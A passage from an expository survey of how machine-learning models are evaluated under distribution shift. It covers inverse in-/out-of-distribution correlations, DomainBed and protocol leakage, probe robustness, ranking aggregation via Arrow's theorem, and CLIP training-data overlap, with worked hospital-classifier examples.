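*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) found similar limits when it tested 76 models for image segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. Performance under corruptions correlated positively, but not strongly, with performance under only one of the two kinds of adversarial attack. Nearly every model failed under the other kind, so those results could not separate good models from bad.

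Even the tools that estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data, for example from the model's confidence, seem to work better on some kinds of shift than on others. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these tools using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers had usually tested them on, but generally failed on natural shifts.

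### When better in-distribution means worse elsewhere

A rising line is not the only possible relation. The simulation by Eastwood and colleagues, with a cause of the answer that stays reliable and a consequence whose noise has variance $v$, shows how the relation can reverse. Take three predictors that put different weights on the consequence and the remaining weight on the cause. Their mean squared errors are:

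| Weight on the consequence | Training domain ($v=1$) | Mild shift ($v=1.5$) | Severe shift ($v=25$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 3.67 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 11.33 |

The predictors keep their training order under the mild shift but reverse it under the severe one. Someone who had studied only mild shifts would conclude that training error is a reliable guide to performance under shift.

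Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals outside simulations. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all the networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new hospital.

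The differences at familiar hospitals were tiny, so Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the layers in each group to rely on different features. These layers covered a much wider range of accuracies. As accuracy at familiar hospitals increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell. Using ordinary training methods, they also found inverse correlations of varying strength on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue.

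Earlier researchers had not seen OOD accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rose. According to Teney and colleagues, Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained models on many datasets in a large transfer study and found several relations between the two accuracies, but never this one. Sometimes both rose together. Sometimes models with the same in-distribution accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, and on some datasets no model did well after the shift.

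Teney and colleagues attribute this to the choice of models. When they kept only the last layers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling lines in their own data disappeared, leaving a vertical band. Many studies go further and discard any model without near-maximal in-distribution accuracy, which excludes models that give up some of that accuracy for better performance elsewhere. This explanation is convincing for Camelyon17, because the same data produce either the falling lines or the vertical band, depending on which models are plotted. It does not establish how common the trade-off is, which Teney and colleagues say is difficult to estimate.

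Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that benchmarks with accuracy on the line may fail to test for spurious correlations, as the table of three predictors illustrates. If a shift made a useful clue misleading, models that relied on it more than others did would fall off the line. A near-perfect line can therefore mean that the spurious correlations still hold in the test set. For example, if the fourth hospital circles tumours in the same way as the first three, classifiers that rely on the ink will be on the line with all the others.

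### Eight tests of language inference

All the comparisons so far concern one shift at a time, or gains over a baseline. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether doing better than expected on one shift goes with doing so on another. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because it has unusually many OOD test sets.

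Boglioni and colleagues trained four sizes of OPT, a family of language models Meta released in 2022, and three sizes of OLMo2, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. They trained each model on at most 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI. Each prompt contained a pair of sentences followed by "Yes or No?", and the model answered by predicting the next word. They removed the pairs with a neutral answer, so guessing scores 50 per cent on every test. At several checkpoints during training, they measured accuracy on the training dataset's test set and on seven others.

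Accuracies on different test sets would probably rise together simply because the model gets better at the task. To remove this effect, they fitted a curve $f^d$ for each OOD test set $d$, predicting the score at checkpoint $t$ from the in-distribution score $s_t^{ind}$. They then calculated how far the real score was from the prediction,

$$e_t^d=s_t^{ood:d}-f^d\big(s_t^{ind}\big),$$

and correlated these differences between test sets:

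$$\rho^{d_1,d_2}=\mathrm{corr}\big(e^{d_1},e^{d_2}\big).$$

The difference $e_t^d$ resembles effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from checkpoints of the same model rather than from a collection of different models. The result is called a partial correlation. A small invented example shows how much it can differ from an ordinary one:

| Checkpoint | In-distribution | Test A | Predicted A | Test B | Predicted B |
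|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% | 54% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 70% | 58% | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| 3 | 80% | 64% | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 | 90% | 74% | 72% | 62% | 64% |

The scores on A and B both rise during training, and their ordinary correlation is 0.76. But whenever the model is two points better than predicted on A, it is two points worse than predicted on B, so the partial correlation is −1.

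In the real data, Boglioni and colleagues found no overall trend. Some pairs of test sets had strong positive partial correlations and others had negative ones. The sign for a given pair could also change from one model to another, so whether two tests agreed depended partly on the model. Larger models did not show more agreement, and the results changed little with the training set (SNLI or MNLI) or with whether the fitted curve was straight.

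The accuracies themselves also show how much depends on the choice of test. These are averages over three runs for the largest model in each family, trained on 128 examples from SNLI:

| Test set | Contents | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | Sentences based on image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| RTE | General inference | 70.7% | 70.9% |
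| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | Cases where simple shortcuts fail | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | Sentences written to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | Misleading paraphrases | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A developer who tested OPT 30B only on MNLI would think that it had learned the task well, but it did no better than guessing on PAWS. Someone comparing it with OLMo2 on MNLI and RTE would call the two models equal, but OPT was 16 points ahead on SciTail and OLMo2 was 20 points ahead on PAWS.

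The partial correlations may be misleading for two reasons. First, when a model is close to guessing on a test, as OPT 30B is on PAWS, ANLI and WNLI, its score varies mostly by chance. Correlations between such variations will have random signs even if robustness is a single trait. OLMo2 32B stayed above 60 per cent on every test in the table, so its correlations should be more informative. Second, neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so a training run supplies far fewer independent observations than it has checkpoints, and large correlations of either sign can arise by chance.

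The study covers one task, and both model families are much weaker than current ones. Training on 128 examples is also unstable: OLMo2 32B, trained on MNLI, averaged 81.8 per cent on SNLI, plus or minus 24.8 points. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the models had seen any of the test sets during their original training. They compared checkpoints of the same model, so a buyer choosing between two finished models cannot directly infer from their correlations whether the one that does better on one shift will also do better on another. The table above provides some evidence on that question, but it contains only two models.

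### General ability and what is left over

The lines and the disagreements can both be real. Suppose that a model's score on each test is the sum of a general ability, which counts equally on every test, and a remainder specific to that test. Across a wide collection of models, general ability might have a standard deviation of ten points and each remainder a standard deviation of two. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests is

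$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+2^2}\approx0.96.$$

A plot of these models would look like strong evidence for a single trait. If we keep only models of similar quality, so that general ability varies by one point instead of ten, the correlation falls to $1/(1+4)=0.2$, although nothing about the models or the tests has changed.

ImageNetV2 is close to the first case, since the accuracy of its models ranges from about 35 to 83 per cent in the table above. Boglioni and colleagues removed the effect of general ability and studied the remaining variation.

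The company can therefore rely on a small suite more for some decisions than for others. If a new classifier is far more accurate than an old one on every test set, it will probably be better on many untested shifts too. But if two finalists both score 95 per cent at familiar hospitals, the choice between them depends almost entirely on the remainders. On Camelyon17, models with such scores could be anywhere from useless to excellent at the next hospital.

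Remainders are sometimes related, because two shifts may change the same feature. Methods that helped with artificial blur also helped with real blur, and a classifier that ignores colour should cope with both pale and dark stains, though it might still rely on the pen marks. To find out whether results on pale slides can replace results on slides without ink, the company would have to test several equally accurate classifiers on both, so it would still need the test on slides without ink.

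## How the choice of suite changes the verdict

Suppose the tumour company has three classifiers that are about equally accurate at familiar hospitals, and tests them on four shifts:

| Classifier | New scanner | Pale stain | No ink | Younger patients | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 65.0% | 40% |
| B | 62% | 62% | 60% | 62% | 61.5% | 60% |
| C | 55% | 55% | 85% | 55% | 62.5% | 55% |

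A has the best mean and B has the best worst case. Suppose two more hospitals that don't use ink lend slides, and each classifier scores the same on these slides as on the earlier ink-free ones. The means over all six test sets are then 56.7 per cent for A, 61.0 for B and 70.0 for C. C now has the highest mean, although the classifiers are the same and the company has learned almost nothing new about them.

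The company chose which shifts to include, how many test sets represent each shift, and how to combine the scores. If it had tested only the new scanner and the pale stain, A would have won on both the mean and the worst case. Adding two test sets of ink-free slides raised their weight in the mean from a quarter to a half, and one extra set would have been enough to put C first. B has the best worst case with either four or six test sets, because duplicating a test set doesn't change the minimum. If the company instead counts how often each classifier beats another, A and B tie on the four original sets with five wins each, and B comes first when all six are counted.

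### Reported gains under a common protocol

Researchers have published many training methods for domain generalisation, often reporting gains over ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled training data. Their studies used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, so it was hard to tell whether a gain came from the method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare eight of these methods with ordinary training under the same conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used seven image datasets, held out one domain at a time and tried 20 random settings for each method. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

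No method's average beat that of ordinary training by more than one percentage point. When settings were chosen using held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent and the best method, CORAL, averaged 67.2. CORAL trains a network so that its features have similar means and covariances in every domain.

Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published result on each of four datasets, scoring 67.5 per cent against 65.5 on Office-Home, for example. They attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that these might also improve other methods. The earlier gains may therefore have been real, but researchers had measured them against weak versions of ordinary training.

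The comparison also depends on how researchers choose a method's settings, such as its learning rate. A developer has no labelled data from the new domain, so the settings have to be chosen on something else. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three rules. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that looks for relations which hold across environments:

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | Ordinary, ColoredMNIST | IRM, ColoredMNIST |
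|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has the better average only in the last row, and only because of ColoredMNIST, where colour is a misleading clue. On the other six datasets, ordinary training is 1.8 points ahead. The rule used in that row relies on labels from the test domain, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmarking method. It shows how well a method can do when someone already knows the right settings, but a developer facing a new hospital does not know them.

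IRM's one-point deficit in the top row also comes mostly from a single dataset. On DomainNet, IRM scored 35.7 per cent and ordinary training scored 41.2. Without DomainNet, the gap between their averages is 0.2 points. A mean gives every dataset the same weight, but datasets where the methods differ widely have the most influence on the ranking. Rotated MNIST had almost no influence, because all nine methods scored between 97.9 and 98.1 per cent on it.

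### Information leaking from the test domain

A common protocol is fair only if the test domains are really new to the models. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways that information about the test domain can leak into DomainBed's protocol.

One factor is pre-training. Most methods start from a network that has already learned to classify ImageNet's labelled photographs, and some of the supposedly unseen domains consist of similar photographs. To find out where the accuracy came from, researchers adapted such a network to the PACS images in two ways. Retraining only the last layer relies mostly on what the network learned from ImageNet, while retraining the whole network makes more use of the training domains. The researchers also used a network's internal features to measure how far each test domain's images lie from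 ImageNet's.

| Test domain | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 104 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

When photographs are the test domain, the network trains on paintings, cartoons and sketches, and adapting all of its layers to them brings no benefit. A high score on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a method can generalise from art to photographs. This matters when comparing training methods, because a method might rank first just by preserving more of what the network learned in pre-training. It matters less to someone who only wants a working system, and Yu and colleagues advise such users to take the strongest pre-trained network available.

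The other leak comes from testing each trained model on a single domain. Researchers who know the test results can pick settings that suit that domain, or narrow the range of settings in advance. Settings that suit several domains at once are harder to find. On three domains of the NICO++ photographs, choosing settings by their test results raised accuracy by 0.49 points when each model had one test domain, but by only 0.10 when it had three. On three other domains, the gain fell from 1.26 to 0.72. These gains are small, but the differences between methods in DomainBed were often no larger.

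Yu and colleagues then tested ten methods under a revised protocol. The networks had learned from ImageNet's images without their labels, and each model had two test domains if the dataset was large enough. Average accuracy and rank for five of the methods were:

| Method | Old protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9% (1st) | 69.0% (1st) | 73.8% (1st) |
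| CORAL | 70.9% (2nd) | 67.8% (3rd) | 71.9% (3rd) |
| Fishr | 70.2% (3rd) | 65.4% (8th) | 71.8% (6th) |
| Ordinary training | 69.6% (6th) | 65.7% (6th) | 71.8% (5th) |
| RSC | 69.0% (7th) | 67.9% (2nd) | 72.0% (2nd) |

Fishr looked better than ordinary training under the old protocol and RSC did not, but the reverse was true under the new protocol with the same type of network. The ranks exaggerate some of the changes, since only 0.2 points separate second place from sixth in the last column. Leakage may not explain all the changes, because Yu and colleagues also tried fewer settings per method and took many of the old scores from other researchers.

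They argue that the new rankings are more trustworthy because they agree better with the rankings of networks trained from scratch. The rank correlations are 0.58 and 0.60 for the new protocol and 0.26 for the old one. This is weak support, because with only ten methods a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

The result for SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, is much firmer. It beat ordinary training on all five datasets in all three columns, so no re-weighting of those datasets could put ordinary training ahead. DomainBed's negative finding applied to the eight methods in its first release, which did not include SWAD. However, none of these five datasets was designed to make a useful clue misleading, as ColoredMNIST was. *OoD-Bench* found no method that beat ordinary training on both kinds of shift,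 so SWAD's lead may not extend to misleading clues.

### Mild and strong shifts

The experiments with noisy digits showed that a verdict can also depend on how strong the shift is. A language model's internal activations contain some information about whether its answer is correct, and researchers train small models called probes to extract it. Some papers reported that probes work well on unfamiliar data, and others that they fail.

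Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, investigated this disagreement with a framework called ProbeDrift, training more than 2,000 probes. They kept the test questions the same and changed the data on which the probes were trained, so harder questions cannot explain a lower score. To score a probe, they discard the answers it considers least reliable, a few at a time, and track the average correctness of the rest. If $\mathrm{AUC}$ is the area under the resulting curve, the score is

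$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{probe}-\mathrm{AUC}_{random}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{perfect}-\mathrm{AUC}_{random}}.$$

A probe that puts the answers in the best possible order scores 1, and random ordering scores 0. These are the scores for short answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, with the training data intended to become steadily less like the test data:

| Training data for the probe | HUQ-SATMD | SAPLMA | Untrained baseline |
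|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, including some for the same task | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset for the same task | −0.14 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The baseline is the probability that the language model assigns to its own answer. It needs no training, so its score is the same in every row. HUQ-SATMD combines this probability with a trained probe. SAPLMA is a small network that takes activations from a middle layer as input.

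Researchers who tested HUQ-SATMD only under the mildest shift (second row) could report that it is robust and slightly better than the baseline. Under the other three, it is far worse than the baseline, and in one case worse than random. Stacey and colleagues found that earlier evaluations tended to use conditions close to the mildest shift.

The table doesn't show how quickly performance declines as the shift grows, because HUQ-SATMD does worst in the middle row rather than the last. The rows differ in the number of training datasets as well as the task, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their levels of shift mix several factors.

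The comparison with the baseline changes for long answers, such as summaries, where SAPLMA stayed above the baseline even under shift. The baseline scored −0.01, no better than random. SAPLMA scored 0.32 when its training data came from the same dataset and between 0.03 and 0.12 under shift. The results also depended on how correctness was judged. On short answers, after training on several datasets for a different task, SAPLMA kept 56 per cent of its in-distribution score when answers were judged by an automatic text comparison, and 71 per cent when they were judged by another language model.

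These differences help explain why the literature disagreed. Among the papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed, no two used the same combination of OOD datasets, and 54 per cent tested only one kind of shift. Forty-six per cent, including some of those that tested only one shift, lacked a strong untrained baseline, so readers could not tell whether a probe was better than no probe.

Stacey and colleagues used their results to design a method that relies on a probe for inputs close to the training data and relies more on the baseline as inputs get further away. On short answers from the Llama model, it scored at least 0.57 in every setting, but on long answers it scored close to zero under every shift. The method needs a good baseline, and it had one only for short answers.

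### Different tasks and different models

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, did for models with several kinds of input what DomainBed had done for image classifiers. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 combinations of training and test domains, and compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training. The table gives average accuracy on three tasks, with the last row showing networks trained on the test domain itself:

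| Method | Kitchen actions (video, sound) | Motor faults (vibration, sound) | Sentiment (video, sound, text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.8% | 69.9% | 65.6% |
| MBCD | 64.9% | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| GMP | 62.6% | 77.5% | 62.4% |
| MOOSA | 63.8% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Trained on the test domain | 71.1% | 99.9% | 75.2% |

MBCD is the best of the nine methods on kitchen actions and the worst on motor faults. GMP is second on motor faults but scores more than three points below ordinary training on sentiment. A paper on only one of these tasks could have presented a different method as the most robust.

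Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only "marginal" improvements over ordinary training and that no method is consistently best. The first conclusion fits the sentiment results, where the largest gain is one point, but not the motor-fault results, where MOOSA gains more than eight. The second is correct, but a developer may instead want to know whether any method is reliably better than ordinary training. Dong and colleagues made ten comparisons in which networks trained on more than one domain, using different datasets and combinations of inputs. MOOSA, CMRF and JAT had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten.

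The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of tasks. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested whether more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, as many researchers have assumed. They used 21 detectors and eight OOD test sets on 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. Up to the accuracy of the standard version, about 76 per cent, more accurate networks tended to support better detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38, so a study limited to these networks would have confirmed the assumption. Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08.

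### Combining test sets that disagree

If test sets rank the models differently, the overall ranking depends on how the evaluator combines the results. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the test sets are voters and the models are candidates. Many benchmarks average the scores. Others, such as the language-model benchmark HELM, use only the rankings and order models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons each model wins.

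A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 limits what any method based on rankings can achieve. With three or more models, no such method can satisfy all of these conditions:

- No single test set determines the overall ranking regardless of the others.
- If every test set ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the test sets order those two.
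- The method produces a consistent ranking from any possible combination of rankings.

Win rates violate the condition about pairs, so adding a third model can change the order of two others. In the tumour example, A and B tie on the four original test sets. If the company adds a weak classifier D that scores 50 per cent on every set, B beats D on all four sets, but A beats it on only three because A scores 40 per cent on ink-free slides, so B ranks first. If D instead scores 70, 50, 30 and 50 per cent, A beats it on all four sets and B on only three, so A ranks first, even though A's and B's own scores have not changed.

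Averages don't have this problem, because a model's mean does not depend on its competitors. But they are sensitive to how widely the scores on each test set are spread. Zhang and Hardt demonstrate this with random labels. If an evaluator keeps a share $\alpha$ of a test set's labels and replaces the rest at random, a score of $s$ becomes

$$\alpha s+(1-\alpha)p,$$

where $p$ is the score on random labels. The models keep their order on that test set, but the differences between them shrink by the factor $\alpha$, as if the set had received less weight. For the tumour classifiers, $p$ is 50 per cent. Randomising a quarter of the labels for the new scanner and the pale stain gives means of 61.3 per cent for A, 60.0 for B and 61.9 for C. C now comes first, although no individual test set has changed its ranking.

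Zhang and Hardt measure how much a benchmark's test sets disagree, which they call its diversity. With $n$ test sets and $m$ models, let $r_i$ be the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar r$ the average of these sums. Then

$$\text{diversity}=1-\frac{12\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2}{n^2(m^3-m)}.$$

The measure of disagreement between test sets is 0 if they all rank the models the same way and close to 1 if their rankings look random. A second measure, sensitivity, is the largest shift in the overall ranking that can be produced by changes that ought not to matter. These changes introduce random labels in benchmarks that average scores, and add weak models in benchmarks that use win rates.

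More diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. Across benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96, with sensitivity measured as the share of model pairs that changed order. For benchmarks that use win rates, the correlation was 0.61. SuperGLUE, a set of eight fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and random labels could reverse the order of 12 per cent of its model pairs. The OpenLLM leaderboard, which has six more varied tasks, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54 per cent of its pairs could change order.

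These are worst cases, found by a search that may randomise nearly all the labels in some test sets, which is close to removing those sets. But even when at least half of every set's labels stayed intact, a model on OpenLLM could move by 45 per cent of the table's length. The 100 models in that analysis were the best of thousands, so many probably had similar scores, which makes their order easier to change.

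The trade-off is a problem for robustness suites, which are supposed to include shifts that affect models in different ways. Earlier evidence showed that gains on one shift often fail to carry over to another, which suggests that a varied suite will often produce an unstable overall ranking. A stable ranking isn't evidence of a good suite, because a suite made of a hundred copies of one corruption would also produce a stable ranking.

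High diversity in this sense also does not imply good coverage. The four original test sets in the tumour example have a diversity of 0.81. Adding the two near-copies introduces no new kind of shift, but it raises the diversity to 0.97 because three sets that favour C now balance three that rank it last.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, point out that real rankings may be orderly enough to avoid Arrow's problem. This is the case, for example, if the models can be arranged on a line so that, in every ranking, they place lower and lower moving away from the top model in either direction. A majority vote on each pair of models then gives a consistent order, apart from ties, and adding another model does not change the result for existing pairs. The tumour classifiers fit this pattern when placed in the order A, B, C.

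In their study, the voters are measures such as accuracy and speed rather than test sets. They examined 3,486 combinations of models and measures on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. In 1,426 of these combinations, the pattern held in every subject. When they ranked models by average rank instead of majority vote, adding another model could change the order of the existing ones in 44 subjects.

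Majority voting protects the result against irrelevant models but not against redundant test sets. If the company had four ink-free sets and one for each of the other three shifts, C would beat both A and B by four votes to three.

### What an average leaves out

Evaluators can also keep the average and report how well it represents its parts. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure for this called HARMONY. They group a benchmark's questions by how similarly a model responds to them, then compare the model's accuracy across the groups. Let $a_i$ be the accuracy on group $i$, $w_i$ the group's share of the questions and $\mu$ the overall accuracy. Each of the $k$ groups receives a share

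$$p_i\propto w_i\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right],$$

where $b$ depends on the typical spread of the accuracies and is at least two percentage points. HARMONY is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i.$$

The score is high when the groups are similar in size and their accuracies are close to the average. If each of the four original test sets counts as a group, B scores 0.99, A scores 0.80 and C scores 0.79. The company would see from these scores that the mean describes performance less well for A and C than for B.

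However, $b$ grows with the spread, so HARMONY does not measure how large the differences are. A classifier that scored 68, 68, 60 and 64 per cent would have the same mean as A and the same HARMONY of 0.80, but its worst result would be 60 per cent instead of 40. The individual scores would be more useful to a buyer than HARMONY.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured HARMONY for 19 language benchmarks and 36 models. They then removed questions that were too similar to others, with more removed from benchmarks with low HARMONY. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed fairly stable, but accuracy on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, often changed by a statistically significant amount. PubMedQA's original average had therefore depended partly on how many questions of each kind it contained. The same pruning could remove near-copies from a robustness suite. But as Uzunoğlu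 and colleagues make clear, HARMONY compares only the parts of an existing benchmark, and it does not measure robustness to shifts outside that benchmark.

Nearly equal averages can hide large differences even when a benchmark has no redundant questions. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five versions of a language model, each on mathematics problems of a single difficulty level, and tested every version on all five levels. The averages were almost identical, but the versions trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones, and those trained on hard problems still did well on easy ones. Training on the level being tested also gave a larger advantage at harder levels, though part of that advantage may come from memory, because Chen and colleagues tested each version on the same problems it had trained on.

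The tumour company can avoid depending on the number of test sets by giving each shift an explicit weight. Let $w$ be the weight of ink-free slides, and divide the rest equally among the other three shifts. The average accuracies in per cent are then

$$A:\ 73.3-33.3\,w,\qquad B:\ 62-2\,w,\qquad C:\ 55+30\,w.$$

A has the best average if $w$ is below about 0.29, and C does if $w$ is higher. B never has the best average, so the company would choose it only to limit the damage in the worst case. To decide between A and C, the company could ask its customers how often they mark slides in ink.

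## When the training distribution is unknown

Before weighting its test sets, the company needs to know which of them involve a shift. That was easy when the classifier had learned only from the three hospitals' slides. Suppose the company now starts from a network that another firm pre-trained on several hundred million web images. Pathologists post slides online for teaching, and some of these may come from the fourth hospital or have ink on them. The fourth hospital's slides would then be out of distribution relative to the company's own slides, but the network may already have trained on similar ones.

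A high score there would then be weaker evidence about hospitals the company has not tested, as with the photographs in PACS. If a network learns only from photographs and still recognises sketches, that is some evidence that it would cope with other unfamiliar styles. Its success on sketches is no such evidence if it has already seen a million of them. A suite with ten shifts may contain only six that are new to the model, and people who can't search the training data can't find out which six.

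### Removing near-copies of the test images

Most of the evidence comes from CLIP, which consists of one network for images and one for text. Training moves each image's features towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It did far better than earlier models on ImageNet-R, the collection of renditions, and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of ImageNet objects. Researchers have also trained versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images that anyone can search for pictures resembling the test images.

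Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the test sketches in LAION-400M, compared with only 0.04 per cent in ImageNet's training photographs. CLIP correctly classified up to 69 per cent of the sketches that had a duplicate in its training data, but only 35 per cent of those with no close counterpart.

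That correlation might arise just because common, easy objects have more lookalikes on the web, so the researchers changed the training data and retrained. Let $s(t,x)$ be the similarity between a test image $t$ and a training image $x$, measured with the features of a CLIP network. They kept a LAION image $x$ only if, for every test image $t$,

$$s(t,x)\le\max_{z\in \text{ImageNet}}s(t,z).$$

After this pruning, no LAION image was closer to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet photograph was. By this measure, the sketches were then as far from CLIP's training data as they are from ImageNet. To reduce computation, the researchers started from a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images. They also added the ImageNet photographs.

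| Near-matches removed | Images removed | Ordinary photographs | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| To the sketches | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| To the renditions | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| To six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

ImageNet-trained models that match CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs score about 14 per cent on the sketches. CLIP scored about 36 points higher, and removing the near-matches from its training data lowered its score by only five points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close resemblance between the training and test images could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

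If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the pruning removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other things. The researchers noted that CLIP might therefore have combined what it learned from sketched cats and photographed dogs to recognise sketched dogs. To rule that out, they would have had to remove every sketch, and they doubted that anyone could say exactly which images count as sketches. A photograph of a tattooed arm, for example, contains a drawing.

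### Removing a whole style

A year later, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), including several of the same researchers, labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They counted an image as natural if it had fine, realistic texture and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and set the thresholds so strictly that about 98 per cent of the images accepted into a category belonged there. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, because in several of them at least 5 per cent of the images belonged to the wrong category.

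They then trained CLIP on 57 million images at a time, with different contents:

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images. On most rendition tests, the model trained only on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on the same number of randomly chosen images. This ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, which suggests that more natural images alone would not have closed the gap.

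The strict thresholds also excluded every ambiguous image, such as a collage, and removing those might have mattered more than removing the renditions. The second row of the table makes this unlikely, because that training set had no ambiguous images either, and the model trained on it still did as well as the one trained on the random set.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of novelty. In the earlier experiment, the training data still contained sketches and the tested objects, so the tests mostly involved new combinations of a familiar style and familiar objects. Renditions still made up at least 6.4 per cent of the images in that study's most heavily pruned set, compared with 7.9 per cent before pruning. CLIP coped well with these new combinations but badly with the later experiment, where the style itself was new. CLIP did learn something about drawings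 from photographs, since its accuracy of 17.8 per cent was far above guessing, and models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same pattern for other domains, but they tested only one division of the data. On unusual viewpoints and other shifts among natural photographs, the model trained only on natural photographs kept all of CLIP's effective robustness. That doesn't show CLIP can handle unfamiliar viewpoints, because nobody had removed photographs with unusual viewpoints from the training set.

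Retraining gives the most direct answer, but it takes several days per model even for a small version of CLIP, and it requires the training data. A customer of a commercial model normally has neither the data nor the means to retrain it.

### Inventing shifts that the web does not contain

Another option is to test on images so strange that few would appear in any web collection. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. Blurred photographs and heavily compressed JPEG files are common online. Their replacement for ImageNet-C applies six artificial distortions at five strengths. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures of matching colour. Another cuts it into bent vertical lines, and the rest add glitches, geometric shapes, stickers or a checkerboard of light and dark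 squares.

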